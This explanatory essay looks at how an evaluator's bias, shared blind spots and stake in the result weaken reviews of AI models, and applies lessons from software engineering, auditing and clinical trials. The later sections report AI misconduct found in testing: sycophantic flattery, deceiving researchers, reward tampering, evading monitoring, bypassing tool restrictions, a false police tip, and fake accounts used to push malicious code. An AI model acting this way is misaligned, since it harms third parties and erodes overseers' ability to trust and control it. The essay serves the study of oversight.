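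In the study, more capable models were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair. Having judges compare the answers on several separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. The study's weak point is its claim that the paired answers were equal in quality. Its two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap it treats as negligible. Human experts agreed with its classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample. Some of the "equal" pairs must therefore contain a better answer, and a judge that wrote the better answer would look biased for correctly choosing it.

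Self-preference also occurs in models that process images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some in every such model it tested. The bias was fairly strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o.

Employers often care most about how a model's work compares with a person's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI employees do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. While that gap remains, an agent that rated its own draft above a human colleague's could discard the better one.

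A model could wrongly prefer its own work without recognising it as its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph crammed with too much information. A human designer drew a clean, simple one. If a model's standards favour fuller graphs, it will draw the crowded version and may then prefer it for the same reason. To test for this, an experimenter could ask the model to choose between its own graph and the designer's, then replace its graph with an equally crowded one by a different model. If the model chose the crowded graph just as often, its standards would be at fault.

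## Mistakes that builder and evaluator share

An impartial evaluator can still miss a builder's mistakes if both hold the same false belief. Suppose a programmer believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, and writes a calendar program that wrongly gives 2100 a 29 February. A colleague with the same belief will approve the code, despite never having seen it before and having nothing to gain from its success.

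Language models can share mistaken beliefs too, often because they learned from much the same text. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, most of the judges' bad verdicts would have remained even without favouritism.

### How often two evaluators miss the same fault

A second evaluator is useful only for the faults that the first one misses. If two evaluators have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss a given fault is

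both miss = m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the evaluators miss faults independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

If each evaluator misses 20% of faults, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16 × the correlation between their misses. Independent evaluators both miss 4% of faults, and evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 both miss 12%. Identical evaluators both miss 20%, so the second review finds no faults that the first missed.

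Independence can matter more than skill in a second evaluator. Suppose the first evaluator misses 20% of faults. If the second also misses 20%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 12% of faults go undetected by both. A second evaluator who misses 60% of faults, but independently of the first, leaves the same 12% undetected, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A high correlation between two evaluators' errors doesn't prove that they share a background. Some faults are hard for anyone to see, so even evaluators with nothing in common will tend to miss them. A reviewer with different training can help catch mistakes that come from shared beliefs, but finding a fault that is hard for everyone to see requires a more capable reviewer or another way of checking.

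### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Reliability estimates for this method had assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

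Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

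Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published test statistic implies that this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two of the Irvine programs each failed on all 71.

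About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

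A reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would presumably approve the same code, although the experiment tested only authors.

Comparing two programs would still have exposed most failures. The published counts show that the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while the average pair failed together on about 13. Independent programs would have failed together less than once on average, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the pair's joint failures by a factor of more than 30.

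The experiment used one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, which found that multiple versions can improve a system's reliability enough to be useful even when their failures are not independent.

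### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

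Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone, but related models agreed more than unrelated ones. In the larger collection, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 points more agreement, and coming from the same company with another 6.6 points.

More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. A developer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

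These percentages measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong, so they can't go into the joint-miss formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If misses were correlated to the same degree, two evaluators that each miss 20% of faults would both miss about 10% of them.

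Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the group was worth, using a standard formula for k judges with an average correlation of r:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question.

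Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But human disagreement explains little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The questions could still be hard for models in ways that human disagreement doesn't capture.

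*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for another group, in which ten openly available judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Because correct votes are correlated too, even a unanimous verdict from the ten was worth only about 3.5 independent votes.

Majority voting can make matters worse because the majority can overrule the one evaluator that detects a problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Investigating every objection might catch more failures than counting votes, but it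 would also produce more false alarms.

### Judges and the models that resemble them

A judge that shares another model's mistakes may also give that model better marks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They measured how similar each model was to each judge by how much more often the two gave the same answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions than their accuracy would predict.

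Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

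Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it will accept wrong answers that match them and reject right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. No judge read or compared answers in that test, so favouritism could not have been the cause.

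Some AI judges do seem to favour answers from related models when they rate quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models rate one another's answers to 596 prompts, and used human ratings to account for real differences in quality. GPT and Claude judges rated answers from their own families higher than the human ratings warranted, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but the leading models' scores were so close that a small bias could change their ranking.

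*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families and found that each favored answers from its own family. No judge saw its own answers in any of the 9,312 comparisons. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

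Their study also shows how easily differences in answer quality can distort such a measurement. Qwen had the best answers and Yi the worst, which made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi fair. Qwen's judge supported Qwen's answers far more than other families' answers, while Yi's judge showed no such gap. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had an advantage of 7.6 points.

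Much of this preference may come from predictability, as with a judge's preference for its own answers. On average, the judge assigned words in a related model's answers about twice the probability it assigned words in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The analysis can't show that predictability caused the preference, because related models may also share standards for what makes a good answer.

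### Preference leakage

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of example answers and then train a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. If the strong model later judges the student, it is marking work that imitates its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) coined the title term for a judge favouring a student because the judge, or a related model, produced the student's training data. Such a judge is involved in building the student even though it did not write the answers it evaluates.

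To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

The leakage score compares how often two judges pick the same student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own student to the same degree, the score for the pair is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot by itself produce a positive score.

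With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage does not affect every pair of judges. Li and colleagues then used the GPT and Gemini families to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
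| An earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3 |
| An earlier student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3 |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

The preference survived almost intact when it passed through an intermediate student. A developer could therefore train on data from a small, obscure model without realising that that model had learned from the judge. Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, but the researchers found no level below which it disappeared.

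Judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. The answers did contain traces of their origin, because a small program trained to identify which of the three models had taught a student was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting features instead cut it to 9.8%. Asking a judge whether it recognises a model's work is therefore a poor test of whether it will be fair to that model.

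Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. On subjective questions, the judge may have taught the student its own taste, and nobody can call that taste wrong without another standard. In practice, a developer may mistake a closer imitation of the judge for a better model. The scores measure preferences between answers, so they don't show how many faults a judge would miss in its student's work.

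### Changing the reviewer, the family or the method

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

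The improvement might come from GPT-5.4's different training, or GPT-5.4 might be a better reviewer. Song couldn't separate these explanations, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Using a different model was not enough by itself, since a single review by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by Claude. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews as fully as the others.

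The errors in Song's test were planted, so Claude may have found them easier to spot than the errors it makes on its own. If so, the benefit of a second model family could be larger in ordinary use than in the test.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used models' natural mistakes. They had models check their own answers, answers from the same family and answers from other families, covering 37 models and nine kinds of task. Their measure was the improvement from keeping only the answers that the checker accepts:

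gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a checker accepts 54 of those and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 77% of the 70 accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points over the original 60%. If the checker accepts 28 of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only about 6 points.

Checking across families brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that solved problems more accurately were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Difficulty may again explain part of this pattern, because the other families included weaker models whose mistakes were probably easier to catch. But even among checkers from other families, those whose solutions most resembled the solver's accepted more wrong answers,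 so similarity between solutions may predict missed errors better than whether the models share a developer.

When all the available reviewers share a gap in knowledge, changing the method of checking can help. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on tasks such as Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. A model that can't solve the puzzle may still notice two sevens in a row. Gains were smaller on factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. For those, looking up the answer should help more than asking another model.

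New evidence may also help more than new reviewers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a test with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources.

A new method can still repeat an old mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes work by Bishop that identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an important source of shared faults. If the calendar program's specification said that every fourth year is a leap year, a test based on it would accept 29 February 2100 as a valid date, but a comparison with a published calendar would reveal the error.

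## Evaluators with a stake in the result

A reviewer may know that 2100 is not a leap year and still approve a calendar program that treats it as one, because a bonus depends on shipping it this month. Commitment, familiarity and shared beliefs make an evaluator overlook or misjudge a fault. A stake in the result can do that too, but it can also affect only how the evaluator acts on a correct judgement. Besides money, the stake can be a hoped-for promotion or loyalty to colleagues who have spent a year on the release.

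### Where a stake can act

When a company wants to release a new AI model, someone has to choose which tests to run, and a fault that none of them covers will not delay the launch. An engineer who proposes another test in the week before launch annoys waiting colleagues, and gets little credit if the test finds nothing. The set of tests can therefore have gaps that suit the company, even if each test is fair.

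Evaluators also have to interpret results close to the pass mark, and they often rerun the test after a narrow failure. Each rerun looks like ordinary care, but rerunning only the failures lets more faulty models pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes 20% of faulty models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The team reruns every failure once and accepts a pass on either attempt. If the two runs are independent, the team passes 36% of faulty models, because the 80% that fail the first run have a 20% chance of passing the second. It fails only 1% of sound models.

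Bias can also enter when a developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a useless product has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than nothing in any one trial. A developer that runs five honest trials and publishes only the best has about a 12% chance of getting a significant result to publish.

Finally, the person who decides whether to release the model may have a stake in the result. Even if an evaluator finds and reports every fault, a manager whose job depends on the launch date could still release the faulty model.

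### Supervisors and the people they hired

Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors' performance ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public-sector organisation. Some supervisors had supported the decision to hire or promote the employee they were rating, some had opposed it, and the rest had no say in it. Supporters gave higher ratings than the supervisors with no say, and opponents gave lower ones.

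The low ratings from supervisors who had opposed an employee's selection suggest that Schoorman mostly measured commitment to an earlier judgement, with little sign of an effect of pay. Supervisors generally benefit from having a good team, whoever picked it, so a stake in the employee's success would not lead them to mark anyone down, whereas having opposed the selection gives them a reason to want to have been right.

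The supporters may have been right, though. People choose colleagues they expect to work well with, and an employee may do better under a supervisor who wanted them. A laboratory experiment can control who works for whom. In *Hiring and escalation bias in subjective performance evaluations*, some managers hired their employee, some were given an employee they had rejected, and some had no say in who was assigned to them. The managers showed escalation bias in all three versions of the experiment.

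Schoorman's findings on opponents suggest that an engineer who argued against a design and lost would raise too many false alarms when reviewing it. Such an engineer may not be an impartial critic, even though nobody could accuse them of being soft on the design.

### Trials run by developers

Companies that sell teaching programmes often run or pay for the trials that test them. In the United States, a good result is worth money because federal law ties some school funding to programmes backed by evidence. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared such trials with independent ones, using the What Works Clearinghouse, a government collection of education research. Their analysis covered more than 150 studies, according to Kappan, a magazine for educators.

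Trials run by a programme's developers showed benefits to pupils that were 70% larger than those in independent trials, according to St. Cloud State University's *The dark side of education research*, which draws on press coverage of an early version of the study. If independent trials of a typical programme found a gain of 5 points on a test, developers' trials would find about 8.5. The researchers checked whether developers simply had better programmes and found evidence against it, according to the abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021).

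Wolf's proposed causes are mostly decisions about what to test and what to report. A developer may call a failed trial a "pilot" and not report it. It may leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or write its own test, which can fit the programme's lessons more closely than a general exam would. A developer can do all of this without misjudging a result. In an interview for The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf allowed for some cases of fraud but put more weight on developers' pride and belief in products they had worked hard on.

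Pride and profit would need different remedies, but this comparison cannot separate their effects. Its developer group includes both trials that developers ran themselves and trials they commissioned from researchers who had not built the programme but were paid by the company that had. Separating the two kinds would give a rough idea of how much of the difference comes from building the programme and how much from paying for the trial. Even then, developers might commission outside trials only for the programmes they were most confident about.

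### Auditors chosen and paid by the polluter

The clearest evidence on how payment affects evaluators comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditors had not designed the plants and did not run them, so their financial stake in the result was almost their only involvement.

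*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

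Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed 52 of every 59 violating plants, or 88%.

The false readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what number the client needed. Bad instruments or careless work would have scattered the readings more widely, with some too high. Replacing the auditors would have done little good, because new ones would have depended on the same client for their fee.

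Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead says that ordinary audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favorable. This greatly understates the effect, because an 80% reduction means that false reports were five times as likely under the old system. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. The plants also cut their emissions, presumably because a bad report had become a real possibility.

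The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to random assignment and central payment alone. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest even when the client is paying. Copying the central pool without the repeat visits might produce a smaller improvement. The fraud was also unusually simple, because the limit was a single number and an auditor could get below it by writing down a lower reading. Evaluators of AI models rarely have such an easy way to please a client, but they also rarely face anyone who can repeat their measurements.

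### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the older version on Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update got through the company's review.

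No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The tests OpenAI did run looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which measured things like thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model.

Internal experts had also spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

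The experts who noticed the problem were involved evaluators. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had absorbed its written guidelines for model behavior. They still sensed that something was wrong, and knowing what the model was supposed to be like may have helped. The failure came afterwards, when the company weighed their unease against the quantitative results.

The numbers were also less independent of the training than they looked. The update had been trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial before launch also counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the model was good, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. The builder and the evaluator shared this error, and a company with no commercial interest could have made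 it too.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI's stake affected the decision. Favouring data from users over the vague impressions of a few testers is a defensible policy, and the account doesn't mention commercial pressure. If the company repeatedly trusted whichever of the two favoured a launch, its interest in launching would be the likely explanation, but a single decision can't show such a pattern.

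OpenAI says that before this episode it mostly used tests for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception to track progress, and that poor results could not directly block a launch. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block future launches, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.

### A cancelled release

About 17 months later, OpenAI did stop a release. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that during internal testing the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned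 to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

This is good evidence that employees of a company with much to gain can find serious faults and get the company to act on them. It is also what OpenAI promised in 2025, though outsiders cannot tell whether that promise made the difference.

The stake may have been smaller than it looks. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and followed it with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so it already had strong new models to sell. Releasing a model that deceives its users could also have cost the company more than cancelling it. A commercial stake favours caution when a fault is obvious and customers will soon find it. It is more worrying when faults are subtle or mainly harm people who are not customers.

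### Anthropic's disclosures

In summer 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had looked for such incidents because a rival had disclosed a similar one. On 9 October it published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved.

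In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website on 18 July, while it was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

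*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. The available evidence points to slow detection rather than concealment. The company had already acknowledged a gap in its monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026. It had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. A company's interests can influence where it looks, since monitoring costs money and can bring bad news, but an understaffed team with no such interest might have had the same gap.

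Anthropic also judged the impact of its own cases to be minimal. This seems fair for the tip, because it never reached a detective. The police department's statement focused on the victims, grieving families and investigators whom false information could harm. The two assessments are compatible, but a company that assesses its own incidents can choose whether to emphasise the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred.

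The August account has a more direct example of how people read borderline results. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, called environments, and some of these accidentally reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and human reviewers decided whether each flag was right. The reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

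The process resembles that of the team that reruns only its failures. People who review only the environments that monitors have flagged can wrongly clear a flawed one, but they cannot catch one that the monitors missed. Haste may explain the mistakes as well as a stake in the result does, because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic doesn't report who the reviewers were, how often they were wrong, or whether they had helped to build the environments. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

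Anthropic also made expensive decisions that went against its own stake. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments, and it reinstated those only after fixing them. Like the cancelled OpenAI release, these decisions show that a developer's stake doesn't always determine what it does.

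### Models that help to test themselves

Developers also use models to check the tests those models will take. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that run certain hacking tests to have the model inspect its test environment first. The model reads the set-up of the sandbox, the sealed computer system meant to contain it, and then tries to escape. People supervise closely, the internet is disconnected, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

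Using the model being tested for the inspection makes sense because a model that can't find a way out when asked to is less likely to find one during the test. But an evaluation may run thousands of times, which gives the model many more chances to find a weakness by accident than it had during the inspection. The inspection also depends on the model reporting what it finds.

The closest a model comes to having a salary or career to protect is training that rewards it for high scores, which can make it pursue a good verdict at the expense of good work. Mythos Preview showed a mild form of this in February, during three days of training that Anthropic later discarded. It began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piled up disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty.

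To see how far this could go, Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. A model like the one trained on those environments would be a poor choice to inspect its own tests. Moving the inspection to a new conversation would not help, because the tendency comes from training.

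Anthropic also relied on automated searches, including one by Claude, to find out what its models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search by AI agents through about 141,000 records of hacking tests, which led to the discovery of three incidents. The search missed a set of records, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic found a fourth incident in those records before METR had judged anything.

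The company then searched roughly 481 million records. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a reviewer that misses 40% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. The people who designed the search may also have had these four in mind, and Claude may overlook behaviour that seems reasonable to the Claude models it is reviewing.

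### The missing comparison

Case reports like these can't show how often a stake in the result causes evaluators to miss failures. If a company approves a faulty system and nobody discovers the fault, there is no case to report. Companies also write most of the reports and choose what to include. A company's admission against its own interest, such as OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers' unease, is easier to believe than a claim that nothing else went wrong.

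No one knows what a detached evaluator would have found in the same position. An outsider testing GPT-4o might have noticed the sycophancy immediately, or might have approved a friendly model with excellent ratings. An outsider might have made the same decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, or made it a month earlier.

One incident did get two separate investigations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created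 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have realised that they were being evaluated. Both organisations had a stake in the result, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had run the test that got out of hand. A stake can most easily bias how evaluators interpret an ambiguous result like this one, but honest researchers could easily disagree about it too.

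Companies also influence who can examine their systems. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The Financial Times revealed this a day before news of Anthropic's agreement with METR. That agreement covers the earlier hacking incidents. According to Anthropic, it gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. These terms are generous, but Anthropic negotiated them and chose the investigator, much as a plant in Gujarat chose its auditor.

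The Gujarat researchers measured false reporting by sending staff back to plants to repeat the measurements. An AI company could do something similar by training known faults into several copies of a model and leaving other copies sound. Its own release team and an outside team would judge all the copies with the same tools and time, without knowing which were faulty. If the company's team missed more faults, its stake might not be the reason, because it would also know the model better and might share its builders' assumptions. Paying some of the outside evaluators only if the model passed would isolate the effect of money.

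## Blinded assessment and adjudication committees

A doctor who expects a new drug to work may see improvement in the patients who took it. Medical researchers guard against this by blinding, which means withholding facts that could sway an evaluator's judgment. In a drug trial, the most important fact to withhold is which treatment each patient received. A blinded doctor may still hope the drug works, but can't tell which patients' results to judge generously. Blinding protects against this bias whatever its source, so researchers don't first have to work out whether the doctor is proud of the drug or owns shares in the company.

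Researchers have compared blinded and unblinded verdicts in trials with hundreds of thousands of patients. Some comparisons found a large bias and others found none.

### How a committee reaches a verdict

Large trials often use an adjudication committee, a group of experts from outside the treating hospitals, to decide whether a patient had a given event, such as a stroke. American and European drug regulators recommend such committees, according to Cochrane's 2016 review of the evidence for them, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*.

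Adjudication usually starts when a hospital reports a possible event. Trial staff collect the scans, test results and notes, and remove anything that shows which treatment the patient had. Two or more experts read the file separately and each give a verdict. If they disagree, another expert may decide, or the group may discuss the case. The committee's verdict then usually replaces the hospital's in the analysis.

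van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, describe one committee's work in detail. It belonged to MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of a procedure for reopening a blocked artery in the brain, with 500 stroke patients. Ninety days after each patient joined the trial, a research nurse telephoned the patient, or someone close to them, and rated the patient's disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). Nobody had told the nurse who had received the procedure, but the patients knew and could easily mention it.

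Staff sent a masked report of each interview to two of the committee's five neurologists, who scored it separately. They disagreed about 75 patients, and a third neurologist settled those cases after seeing the nurse's score and both of theirs. The committee changed 53 of the nurse's 500 scores, each by one point, which barely affected the estimated benefit of the procedure. It changed about one score in ten in both the treated and the untreated group, so the nurse had not favoured either.

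Experts who vote separately can correct one another's errors. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) gives the example of three experts who each report an event in 10% of the patients who had none. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 2.8% of those patients. The benefit shrinks if the experts tend to make the same errors, as it does with model judges. Discussing cases as a group may help the experts reach better verdicts, but it can also make their errors more alike, particularly if everyone follows one dominant member.

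### The ratio of odds ratios

To compare two sets of assessors, researchers use an odds ratio to calculate how effective the treatment looks according to each. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the untreated group. If the event is bad, an odds ratio below 1 means the treatment appears to help.

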